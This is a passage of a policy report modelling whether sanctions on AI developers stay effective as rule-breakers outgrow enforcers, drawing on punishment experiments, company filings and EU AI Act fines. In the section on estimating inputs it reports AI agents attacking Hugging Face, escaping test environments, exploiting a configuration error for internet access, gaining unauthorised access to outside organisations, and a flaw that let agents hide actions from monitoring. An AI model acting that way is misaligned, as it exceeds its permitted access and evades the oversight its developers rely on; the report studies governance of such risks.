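In the 2015 game, players could only cooperate fully or not at all, so a punished player could not respond by cooperating slightly more. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) removed that restriction by letting another 120 people choose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. Both players earned a unit for each second until the shorter time ran out, and whoever had chosen the shorter time got a bonus of six units. A strong player's punishment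 now took six units from the target. Punishment still had no detectable effect on how much the target cooperated in the next round, and this time both weak and strong players retaliated, whether their partner was weak or strong.

The two experiments also show how often people punish a partner who has cooperated less than they have:

| Punisher and target | 2015 game | 2016 game |
| --- | --- | --- |
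| weak player punishes weak player | 25% | 19% |
| weak player punishes strong player | 31% | 14% |
| strong player punishes strong player | 39% | 30% |
| strong player punishes weak player | 59% | 41% |

An enforcer facing a violator that has outgrown it is like a weak player with a strong partner. Weak players punished strong partners more often than weak ones in the 2015 game and less often in the 2016 game, so it isn't clear whether people give up punishing stronger targets. But they let most violations pass in both games, whereas the model assumes that compliers punish every violator they meet.

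Suppose compliers in the five-developer example punished only 31% of the time. The average λ and γ would both fall to 31% of their former values, the compliance threshold would rise from 1/6 to 0.29, and the deterrence limit would drop from 16 to about 5. A violator whose relative strength doubled every year would reach that limit after 28 months instead of 48. If compliers punished only 14% of the time, the threshold would be 0.51 and the limit about 2.2, which the same violator would reach after 14 months. These rates come from pairs of students, so the dates are only illustrative, but an enforcer's reluctance to act could shorten the window by years even if the violator grows no faster.

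Players cooperated more with strong partners than with weak ones. In the 2015 game, weak players cooperated in 77% of rounds with a strong partner and 70% with a weak one, and strong players in 84% and 78%. The 2016 game showed the same tendency. Bone and colleagues suggest that the threat of a strong partner's punishment may be enough to promote cooperation even if the punishment itself has no effect. If so, sanctions would be better at protecting compliance than at restoring it, and an enforcer should worry more about the recovery limit. But the expected fine doesn't fully explain the players' choices. A strong player who defected against a cooperating strong partner gained two units and lost only 1.6 to punishment on average, yet cooperation was highest in those pairs.

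Results from pairs may not carry over to groups, where several people can punish the same violator. In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) ran a public goods game whose players differed in how effectively they could punish. Groups with unequal powers were as cooperative and efficient as equal groups with the same average effectiveness. Strong punishers contributed about as much as other members, punished more and earned more. This fits the narrower reading of Feng and colleagues' model, in which inequality does harm only where it weakens sanctions on the strong.

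The result has two important limits. Players couldn't see who had punished them, as Bone and colleagues note, so they couldn't retaliate. The comparison also holds average effectiveness constant, whereas a violator that outgrows its enforcers makes their punishment less effective with nothing to compensate. By contrast, *The Effects of Social Distance and Asymmetric Reward and Punishment* reports less cooperation when the two sides had unequal punishing power than when they had equal power.

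### When the gains carry over

In all of these games, the experimenters assigned strength at the start, whereas Gächter and colleagues let players earn it. Groups of four played for 10 or 15 rounds. Each player began with 20 tokens and carried whatever they had at the end of one round into the next as their budget. The pool grew by half and was split equally, so contributors got back 0.375 of each token they put in. In 36 of the 74 main groups, players could also pay one token to remove three from another player.

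A free-rider in this game can outgrow the people who would punish it. Suppose three players contribute everything, the fourth contributes nothing, and nobody punishes. After one round the free-rider has 42.5 tokens and the others have 22.5 each, so its relative strength ρ is 1.9. This ratio rises to 2.7 after two rounds and 6.5 after ten. Each contributor would have to spend 6% of its wealth in the first round and 38% in the tenth to cancel what the free-rider gains by holding back its tokens. This share rises in proportion to ρ, as λ does in the closing-time calculation.

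The resemblance ends there, because the free-rider's growth depends on the other players' contributions. In this example ρ can never exceed 9, and if everyone stopped contributing, nobody's wealth would grow. The contributors could also ruin the free-rider at any point, since three players who each remove three tokens for every one they spend can together destroy nine times what each of them has. Ruining it would cost each contributor about 21% of its wealth after the first round and 73% after the tenth. Gächter and colleagues warn that a rich player can be largely immune to punishment if poorer players can afford only fines that are small compared with its wealth, but in this example the free-rider only becomes more expensive to punish.

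Punishment didn't make the groups richer overall:

| Tokens held by the whole group | Without punishment | With punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mean after 10 rounds | 440 | 540 |
| median after 10 rounds | 299 | 143 |
| mean after 15 rounds | 1,503 | 713 |
| median after 15 rounds | 422 | 248 |

In the 10-round games, players who could punish each other contributed about 60% of their tokens, compared with about 35% in the later rounds of games without punishment. But fines and fees destroyed tokens that would otherwise have kept growing.

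Whether punishment did harm is less certain. *Growth and Inequality in Public Good Games* (Gaechter, Mengel and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, claimed that punishment reduced wealth on average. The published version says that punishment did not increase wealth and in some cases reduced it. After 15 rounds, one statistical test found significantly lower wealth with punishment, while another found no significant difference (p = 0.372). One group without punishment had 8,687 tokens, and leaving it out would shrink the gap in mean wealth between groups with and without punishment from 790 tokens to about 280.

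The averages also obscure large differences between groups that could punish. The best of these groups reached 2,724 tokens after ten rounds, compared with 1,663 for the best group without punishment, but several destroyed everything they had. A group's wealth in the second round was much more strongly correlated with its wealth in the tenth when members could punish (0.82) than when they could not (0.48). Early inequality was associated with low final wealth only in groups that could punish.

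That looks a lot like a compliance threshold, with groups on one side thriving and groups on the other collapsing. But the failing groups in the experiment seem to have been caught up in punishment and counter-punishment, mostly in the early rounds, whereas in the equal-strength model nobody takes revenge, and compliance dies out because rule-breakers do better.

Gächter and colleagues suspect that free-riders often held the power to punish, because they tend to be the richest players. In the more unequal 10-round groups, people spent an average of 1.5 tokens on punishing those who had contributed a larger share than they had, and 1.1 on punishing those who had contributed a smaller share. But in the 15-round games, even the more unequal groups spent more on punishing those who had contributed a smaller share (1.3 tokens against 0.8).

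Another treatment gives more direct evidence that inequality was part of the problem. When the experimenters divided each group's wealth equally after every round, contributions were about 24 tokens higher with punishment than without it. However, they also switched from paying people based on the last round to paying them based on a random one, which could have affected behaviour too.

### A price that rises with the fine

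In Gächter and colleagues' game, removing the hundredth token is as cheap as removing the first. Rockenbach and Wolff (2019), in *The Dose Does it*, made large fines disproportionately expensive. Removing p tokens from another player cost the punisher

$$c(p)=\frac{p}{3}+\frac{p^3}{2000}$$

They chose this function because, outside the laboratory, a weak individual finds it increasingly difficult or risky to punish a strong and experienced one. For small fines the first term dominates, and the price is close to the usual one token for every three removed. The second term takes over as the fine grows:

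| Tokens removed | Cost to a lone punisher | Total cost if three players split the fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 23.5 | 11.5 |
| 60 | 128 | 32 |

A lone punisher loses more than the target once the fine passes about 37 tokens. Taking a tenth of a violator's wealth costs 3.8 tokens if the violator has 100 and 128 if it has 600, so a sixfold increase in wealth makes the same proportional fine 33 times as expensive. Punishing jointly also saves more under this cost function than under Lanchester's square law. When three players split a fine of 60 evenly, each pays a twelfth of what one player would pay alone, compared with about a ninth under the square law.

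But the target's wealth doesn't appear in the formula. A fine of 60 tokens costs the punisher 128 whether the target is richer or poorer. Punishment therefore becomes less effective when everyone grows at the same rate, much as it does in Hirshleifer's difference formula. Near the end of the experiment, the four members of one fairly typical group had about 1,250 tokens in total. A player with 300 tokens could spend them all and remove only 82 from an equally rich neighbour. So the experiment represents the difficulty of imposing large fines, but not specifically the difficulty of punishing somebody stronger.

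The rest of the game resembled Gächter and colleagues' version. Seventy-two people played in 18 groups of four for 20 rounds, and wealth carried over between rounds, with a supplement of two tokens each time. Nine groups could punish, and their final wealth did not differ significantly from that of the other nine (p = 0.730). With so few groups, the comparison could easily have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. Still, together with the larger experiment, this result makes it less likely that punishment failed there only because large fines were too cheap.

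### Early punishment and retaliation

Rockenbach and Wolff then looked for what separated the successful groups from the others. Among groups that could not punish, those that contributed more in the first round ended up richer (correlation 0.68, p = 0.045). Among groups that could punish, this relationship was much weaker and not significant. Those in which somebody punished in round 2 or 3 ended up poorer than those in which nobody did, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.063).

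Early retaliation was much more common in groups with what Rockenbach and Wolff call heavy first-round punishment. The term is a little misleading because it refers to how many people punished, not the size of their fines. A group counts as heavy if all its high contributors punished somebody in the first round. In every other group, none did. So the experiment compares immediate punishment by all the high contributors with a slower start, and it can't identify the best size for a fine, despite the paper's title.

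The link from heavy first-round punishment to final wealth is also weaker than the abstract implies. It isn't significant by itself (p = 0.191), and the argument depends on two steps, from early punishment to retaliation and from retaliation to lower wealth, each measured across the same nine groups. Individual choices do support the link, since players raised their contributions after a fine about three times as much in groups that had been slow to start punishing. But a long wait didn't work especially well for one group, which hardly punished at all until round 19 and did only about as well as the median group without punishment.

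For AI, this finding is in tension with the closing-time calculation. Under that calculation, a sanction should work best in the first round, when everyone in the experiment was equally strong. But the calculation omits the possibility that the target takes offence and retaliates while it still can. However, a slow start was relatively safe in the laboratory partly because a free-rider's lead depended on the others continuing to contribute. A developer that speeds up by dropping safety work would keep its advantage whatever its rivals did, so delaying sanctions could be riskier with AI.

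### Lending power to one enforcer

If individual enforcers are too weak, they could combine their powers. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Building the Leviathan* with 350 people, who played in groups of five over 20 rounds. Each player started with one unit of punishing power and in some groups could give any part of it to other members. A player paid one token for each punishment point, and each point removed as many tokens as the player had units of power. Four players acting separately would pay 16 tokens in total to remove 16 from a free-rider. If three of them gave all their power to the fourth, that player could remove the same 16 for four tokens. Pooling therefore made punishment cheaper, although the group's total power stayed the same.

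Cooperation declined steadily in groups that couldn't transfer power, but increased slightly where players could choose who received their power. Contributions rose both after someone had paid a fine and when the strongest member gained power, which again suggests that threats matter.

Transferring power helped only when group members chose who received it. Gross and colleagues imposed the same transfers that 27 groups had chosen on 27 other groups, whose decline in cooperation did not differ significantly from that of groups without transfers. Even when members could choose, cooperation rose in only 17 of the 27 groups. Members of the other ten gave away similar amounts of power for most of the game, but they were less likely to give it to someone who reliably punished free-riders. A coalition of AI enforcers would probably face the same problem, since its strongest member might be the least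 willing to act, or might itself be the violator.

Punishing also left the powerful players with lower earnings than the group average. This didn't weaken them as enforcers, because power in this game didn't depend on wealth. If a laboratory fell behind because it policed the others, the others would have to make up its losses or accept a weaker enforcer.

People do sometimes accept the role anyway. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, found that groups tacitly left the punishing to their strongest member, even when that member lost money by it. Groups can also pay for enforcement in advance, as a town pays for its police. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), most people chose this arrangement over punishing each other directly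 when it also penalised cooperators who didn't help to punish, even though they had to pay when there were no violators. This arrangement would address the second-order free-riding that the equal-strength model assumes away, and could stop the willingness to punish from drifting away when no one is breaking the rules.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested the central claim, that violators' compounding gains can make punishment too weak to restore compliance. Gächter and colleagues come closest, because free-riding in their game makes a player richer, so later fines are smaller relative to that player's wealth. But a free-rider's wealth doesn't grow independently in their game, and they didn't measure how the effect of a given fine changed as the target's relative wealth increased. They also didn't vary how quickly free-riders pulled ahead, which would be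 necessary to find the speed at which punishment stops working.

A direct test could put 20 players into random groups of five each round, using the five-developer payoffs. Violators would become 20% stronger relative to enforcers every round, with λ rising and γ falling in proportion. Four of the players would be computer programs that break the rules until punishment becomes possible, then copy whichever strategy earned more. If the other 16 players complied, compliance would start at 80%, where the recovery limit is 4.5. The violators' relative strength would pass that limit after about eight rounds and the deterrence limit after about fifteen.

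The experimenter could then allow punishment after four rounds in some sessions and after twelve in others. In the model, compliance rises at first when punishment starts after four rounds (ρ = 2.1) and falls when it starts after twelve (ρ = 8.9), even if every complier punishes. If compliance rose in both cases, the recovery limit would be wrong or would have to be much higher. If compliance fell in both because the players feuded, retaliation would matter more than relative strength.

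Such a test would also expose a simplification in the calculation, which gives all violators the same strength. Someone who first breaks the rules in round 12 has had little time to grow stronger, so enforcers could still punish that person easily. A regime might therefore still deter newcomers long after losing control of its first violator. Researchers could measure this by recording whether the human players complied after seeing that nobody could stop the programs.

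### From students to firms and states

The stakes in these games were small. When a strong player punished someone, the target lost 24 pence in the 2015 game and 12 pence in the 2016 one. Bone and colleagues suggest that punishment may have failed to change behaviour because the penalties were small, or because neutral labels such as "type 1" didn't make anybody feel dominant or subordinate. Their players also couldn't escalate, whereas a regulator can begin with a warning and end with a shutdown order. In Rockenbach and Wolff's game, a player who finished with ten times as many tokens as another received only about 1.9 times as much money, which may have reduced the temptation to pull ahead.

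Provoking someone stronger can have far worse consequences outside the laboratory. Bone and colleagues cite a field study of littering in which both men and women were more likely to confront women than men, and fear of retaliation was the most common reason people gave for not confronting a litterer. The weak players who punished strong partners 14% or 31% of the time may have done so less often if they had had more to lose. The title *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations in the field* indicates that people may also not punish worse offences more heavily.

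Firms and states also decide differently from students. A board with lawyers and several weeks to think is less likely to punish out of anger, so the feuds in these games may exaggerate the danger of retaliation. It is also less likely to punish on principle at its own expense. If every player in Gächter and colleagues' game were selfish and fully rational, and knew that the others were too, nobody would contribute and nobody would punish. The closer companies come to this behavior, the less they can rely on the goodwill that kept contributions going in the laboratory. Professional enforcers might behave differently again, and researchers can recruit them, as Dickinson, Masclet and Villeval (2015) did with police commissioners in *Norm Enforcement in Social Dilemmas*.

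It is also uncertain how the benefits of safety depend on each developer's contribution. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) found that inequality can increase a group's total payoff when returns are linear, but reduces it when the group benefits only if contributions pass a threshold. The public goods games with punishment described here mostly have linear returns, as does the equal-strength model. AI safety could be closer to a threshold if one careless developer can cause a disaster that the others' precautions don't prevent. In that case, a group with three compliant members and one strong rule-breaker would look fairly successful in the laboratory but could still fail in practice.

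## Estimating the inputs for AI developers and their enforcers

Anthropic's revenue grew almost twelvefold, from $386 million in 2024 to $4.585 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.286 billion, fourteen times the figure for the same months of 2025. These numbers come from the company's S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Putting that growth into the closing-time formula without adjustment would imply that sanctions on AI developers will stop working within months.

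The growth advantage g counts only the growth that a developer gets by breaking safety rules, so it shouldn't be estimated from the developer's total growth. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, while the company still promised to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. It dropped the promise in February 2026, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Anthropic might have grown even faster in 2025 without the promise. g should measure that difference, but we can't calculate it from Anthropic's revenue figures.

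Suppose a developer that skips safety work grows at a rate r, and safety work takes up a share f of a careful developer's time. The careful developer then grows at (1 − f)r. If the enforcer grows at a rate e, the violator's relative strength rises at

$$r - e = \underbrace{fr}_{g} + \big[(1-f)r - e\big]$$

The bracket is the rate at which careful developers outgrow the enforcer. It is zero if the enforcer is a careful developer. A regulator whose resources never change has e = 0, so every developer outgrows it, including those that follow all the rules.

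### What safety work costs a developer

The best evidence on f comes from OpenAI, which paused some of its work twice in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it halted reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

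The two pauses add up to 25 days. Pauses would take up about 7% of the year if OpenAI had no others, and 27% if every quarter went like July to September 2026.

Both figures could be too high or too low. Neither pause stopped all research, so the loss may be smaller than 25 days. It may also be larger, because a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold when OpenAI described the first pause in August. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving an amount, but it had a reason to make the losses sound large, since it was explaining its precautions to a public that had just learned of the attack.

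A larger problem is that a violator might not save the 25 days. OpenAI paused because its agents had already escaped its test environments, so part of the delay resulted from earlier weak security. Before it resumed training in October, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. A developer that skipped the pause would have kept training with those flaws in place.

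The computing power needed for monitoring is easier to estimate. OpenAI estimates that checking its models' behaviour adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. A developer that doesn't monitor could therefore get up to 1.2 times as much work out of the same chips. This one-off gain raises the starting value of ρ from 1 to 1.2 at most. It adds to g only if the developer keeps reinvesting the spare computing power in making better models.

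Other shortcuts seem to save days or weeks. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but a spokesperson at first pointed to the older model's evaluations. A week later, Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher thinks was the model that had been running all along. Google says it ran additional safety tests before the release, in which case the shortcut saved a week of paperwork but no testing time.

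xAI's framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week after publishing that limit, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. Gallagher works for the Midas Project, which campaigns on exactly these issues, and the companies dispute some of its readings. Still, all four companies in Gallagher's account (Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic) bent, ignored or rewrote a commitment, so it would be generous to assume that 80% of developers comply.

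Anthropic's statements suggest it thinks f is large. Holden Karnofsky, who helped write its original safety policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them would have required a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. Companies can misjudge how much a delay would hurt them, though, and Anthropic has never tested this by delaying.

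### When breaking the rules costs more than it saves

Rule-breaking can also slow a developer down, in which case g is negative and the sanction window doesn't close. US export controls showed how this could happen when they took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market altogether three days after launch. Leicht's *Locked Down* attributes the controls to an administration that "did not feel included" in the release. They weren't a sanction in the sense used here, because Anthropic hadn't broken an agreed safety rule. But a developer that gained 25 days by skipping safety work and then lost its whole market for 25 days would be roughly back where it started.

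Customers could do similar damage. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. If all five left, a company growing twelvefold a year would need about six weeks to replace that revenue, longer than the 25 days.

It isn't clear that customers would leave. In the summer of 2026, one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. This is weak evidence that customers were indifferent, because the count would still include a customer who left in August. The figures for 2027 will be a better test.

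### Money, computing power and staff

A prospectus is a good source on a developer's size because a company that misleads investors in one can face lawsuits. But the net loss it reports can make the developer look weaker than it is. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that arose because Anthropic had become more valuable. The company's operating loss was $693 million, and it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

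Its computing contracts are larger still. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* puts the contracts named in the filing at about $637 billion, and Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. The contracts will give Anthropic a great deal of computing power, but they also require it to keep growing. At the second quarter's pace of $11.56 billion, it would take almost 14 years of revenue to pay $637 billion. An enforcer that could halt Anthropic's sales for a few months would therefore have strong leverage over it.

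Enforcers' strength is much harder to estimate. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the US government as short of technical expertise and regulatory capacity in this area. Leicht thinks independent evaluators now have more expertise than anyone else outside the developers. Even they depend on access to developers' systems. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

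An open letter to European leaders, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), points out that the EU AI Act's most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it is a research body and can't fine anyone.

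Budgets and head counts for these bodies would help to estimate e, but they would be a poor measure of ρ. To keep pace with Anthropic's revenue, an agency would have needed fourteen times as many staff within a year, which no agency will get. But the US government didn't need thousands of new officials to take Fable 5 off the market. Staff matter most when an enforcer has to find and prove a violation. After that, its legal powers matter more, and these don't shrink when the developer hires more people.

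### Europe's fine

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to punish developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also inspect models and restrict access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

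A fine tied to turnover should keep up with a growing company, but this one trails a year behind. If a company triples its revenue every year, its turnover last year was a third of this year's, so the largest possible fine is 1% of current turnover:

$$\frac{3\%}{3} = 1\%$$

For Anthropic in 2026, a fine capped at 3% of the preceding year's turnover could be at most about $138 million, roughly what the company took in on an average day in the second quarter. The cap jumps each January, when a new year's turnover becomes the base. A fine in early 2027 could be at least 3.5 times as large as one in late 2026, because revenue in the first half of 2026 alone was 3.5 times that of all of 2025.

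Whether the fine can deter anyone depends on what the violator gains. A developer that is 25 days ahead of where it would have been has extra revenue, and the faster it grows, the more the lead is worth:

| Revenue grows each year by a factor of | Largest fine, as a share of current turnover | Extra revenue from a 25-day lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 1% | 7.8% |
| 12 | 0.25% | 19% |

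The fine exceeds the extra revenue only for companies that grow by less than about 37% a year. This assumes that a delay in training delays revenue by the same number of days, which is probably too pessimistic about safety work. It also counts revenue, when a company might care about profit. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter was about 8% of revenue. If that margin also applied to the extra revenue, a company tripling every year would gain only about 0.7% of turnover from the lead, and a fine of 1% would be enough. For a company growing twelvefold, the fine would be less than a sixth of the gain even when the gain is measured in profit.

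American penalties are smaller. California's SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, allows at most $1 million per violation, or about 11 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter. A Senate bill introduced in September would allow up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills' *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026). That would be 0.2% of Anthropic's daily revenue that quarter. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act's emergency fine of $20 million a day would be about 16%.

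In 2025 Anthropic recorded $1.5 billion for its settlement with authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. That was a third of its revenue that year and about eleven times the largest fine the AI Act would allow on that revenue. The company's revenue still grew fourteenfold over the following year. Copyright isn't a safety rule, and the settlement may have changed how Anthropic collects books, but a fine a tenth the size seems very unlikely to change how fast it trains models.

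A company that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU (a made-up share) and tripled its revenue every year would lose twenty times as much from being shut out of that market for a year as from the largest fine.

### How the EU has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

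OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents about their agents' attacks, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to the Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Lawyers doubt whether the EU AI Act applies, because it exempts research and the attacks began during testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply inside a test, but argues that they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. A court might have to decide whether the Act applies before anyone pays a fine.

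By late November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was asking both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November mentions no fine. In four months, a company that triples every year grows by 44%, and one that grows twelvefold more than doubles. No one has shown that either company broke the Act, and careful investigators should take some time, but an enforcer whose strength is fixed becomes weaker relative to a growing company with each month that passes.

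The EU also has to consider how a fine could hurt Europe. After Brussels announced that it would fine Google €890 million under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In the model, this raises the punishment cost λ for a reason that has little to do with the company's strength. The Google case is also evidence that the Commission will announce a large fine despite American pressure.

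### Influence and dependence

AI companies could easily afford to spend more on politics. NDTV Profit put spending on the fight over AI in the 2026 midterm elections at about $110 million, less than Anthropic took in on an average day of the second quarter. If the price of escaping a sanction stays fixed, as it does under a subversion ceiling, a company growing this fast will eventually find it trivial to pay. But the midterms showed that money doesn't reliably buy the result, so we can't use the spending figures to estimate X, the price at which an enforcer gives up.

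Some developers are also asking for enforcement. The rules Lehane wants include a duty to promptly notify, in writing, anyone whose systems a model breaks into. This would shorten the detection delay. OpenAI has already told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though it had little choice but to admit some of it after the Hugging Face attack became public.

However, a developer can sincerely want binding rules for everyone and still keep its own obligations as light as the law allows. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before the law took effect, according to Gallagher, the company published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it and left its detailed safety policy voluntary. A player in a public goods game would behave roughly this way if it was willing to contribute but afraid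 of being the only one.

More than half of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue) each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in a year, but that is a small bill for companies of their size and doesn't show that losing Claude would do them much harm. The roughly 250 customers that each spent $10 million or more are better evidence of dependence. Nobody has published a figure for d, the share of a developer's losses that would come back to the government punishing it.

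Leicht argues that the US government and the leading AI developers depend on each other, but that the government has the stronger position. It needs the developers for its strategic position and for the stock market. The developers need chips, data centres and investors, all of which a government can influence, and they will accept a lot of control to keep competing. He describes officials with no specific legal authority asking developers to delay releases, and developers agreeing because they fear something worse. According to Leicht, OpenAI temporarily held back its 5.6 series after such a request.

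He also suggests that a government could use advanced AI to monitor rival developers and the chip trade, which would make its control last. If he is right, e is large for the US government, and its relative strength against developers could rise over time. He doesn't welcome this, because secret decisions by intelligence agencies could replace public safety rules. His evidence covers only one government. The EU and individual American states can't take a model off the world market in three days. Even a government with this much power might not use it to enforce safety rules.

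### How quickly enforcers catch up

Copying could hold ρ down even if g is high. As a rough data point, Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and that by July 2025 nearly all the other frontier companies, including Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, had reproduced the approach. The lag for this one important technique was therefore at most about ten months among companies already near the frontier.

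Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could give weaker enforcers the same benefit. If enforcers were L months behind and strength tracked capability exactly, relative strength would settle at these levels:

| Lag behind the violator | Violator triples yearly | Violator grows twelvefold yearly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | ρ = 1.3 | ρ = 1.9 |
| 10 months | ρ = 2.5 | ρ = 7.9 |

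Only the last of these is above the recovery limit of 4.5 for 80% compliance, but this is not fully reassuring because strength doesn't track capability exactly. A regulator with a ten-month lag can download a model roughly as capable as the violator's was ten months earlier. But the regulator doesn't have $132 billion in cash, contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power, or thousands of large customers, and it may not even have enough chips to run many copies of the model. An estimate of the lag is therefore much more useful for judging whether an enforcer can understand and test a violator's system than for judging whether it can win a long dispute.

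Open models are also available to everyone. Leicht expects careless developers and people with bad intentions to get dangerous capabilities through them, which would give enforcers more violators to handle. Governments may respond by restricting open models and limiting who can use the best closed ones. Such restrictions by the United States would keep capabilities from some violators but also increase the lag for European regulators.

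### Low and high inputs

The two sets of inputs used here for the closing-time formula are this report's own estimates. Both assume, as before, that doubling ρ doubles the punishment cost and halves the sanction force. In the low set, a developer triples every year, and a careful one loses 7% of its time to safety work. In the high set, a developer grows as fast as Anthropic did in 2025, and a careful one loses 27%. The high set also includes the 1.2-fold head start from skipping monitoring and assumes that only half of all actors comply.

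| | Low inputs | High inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly growth without safety work | 3 times | 12 times |
| Share of time that safety work takes (f) | 7% | 27% |
| Growth advantage (g) | 0.075 a year | 0.68 a year |
| Starting relative strength | 1 | 1.2 |
| Actors complying | 80% | 50% |
| Time to recovery limit, enforcer is a careful developer | 20 years | 12 months |
| Time to deterrence limit, enforcer is a careful developer | 37 years | 46 months |
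| Time to recovery limit, enforcer never grows | 17 months | 3 months |
| Time to deterrence limit, enforcer never grows | 30 months | 13 months |

When careful developers are the enforcers, the two estimates of the recovery limit differ by a factor of 20. Uncertainty about f accounts for a factor of four, and uncertainty about general growth and about the starting point each account for a factor of a little over two. Because f contributes the most, the most useful thing developers could disclose is how many days of research they lose to their safety rules. Their revenue, which investors already receive to the nearest million dollars, matters less here.

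If the enforcer never grows, breaking the rules barely speeds up a developer's gain in strength relative to it. A developer that kept every rule would reach the same relative strength only about a month later with the low inputs, and about two and a half months later with the high ones. Such a regulator is losing power over the whole industry, and catching violators sooner won't solve that problem.

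Some of the longer times can't be right because they assume growth that couldn't last that long. If a company with Anthropic's 2025 revenue grew twelvefold every year for 46 months, it would take in about $63 trillion a year, around half of what the world produces. Tripling every year for 20 years is even less plausible. Growth will slow well before then, and g will fall too because it is a fraction of growth. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth had already slowed in the third quarter of 2026, though he expects it to pick up again. The 20 years in the table therefore means only that, at the low values, general growth and occasional pauses wouldn't close the window between developers in any period worth planning for.

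The formula can't produce a date because the starting value of ρ is an assumption. Nobody has measured Anthropic's strength against the AI Office's, and there may be no single number for it. The office could be very strong if it bans a model but very weak if it has to prove in court what happened inside a test. Another assumption is that sanctions weaken as the violator grows, but for a company growing at a steady rate, the Article 101 fine stays at the same share of turnover. The fine therefore either outweighs the gain from a violation from the start or never does.

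The inputs support conditional conclusions. If rule-breaking leads to bans or lost customers that set a developer back by more than the 25 days it saves, g is negative and developers can go on sanctioning each other indefinitely. If pauses stay as rare as two a year, the window between developers stays open for the foreseeable future. It could close in about a year if every quarter resembles the third quarter of 2026, growth stays at twelvefold and half of the industry is already breaking the rules. A regulator that starts level with a developer, with fixed resources and sanctions that weaken as the developer grows, has between 3 and 17 months before it can no longer restore compliance.

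## Deciding whether to sanction early or wait

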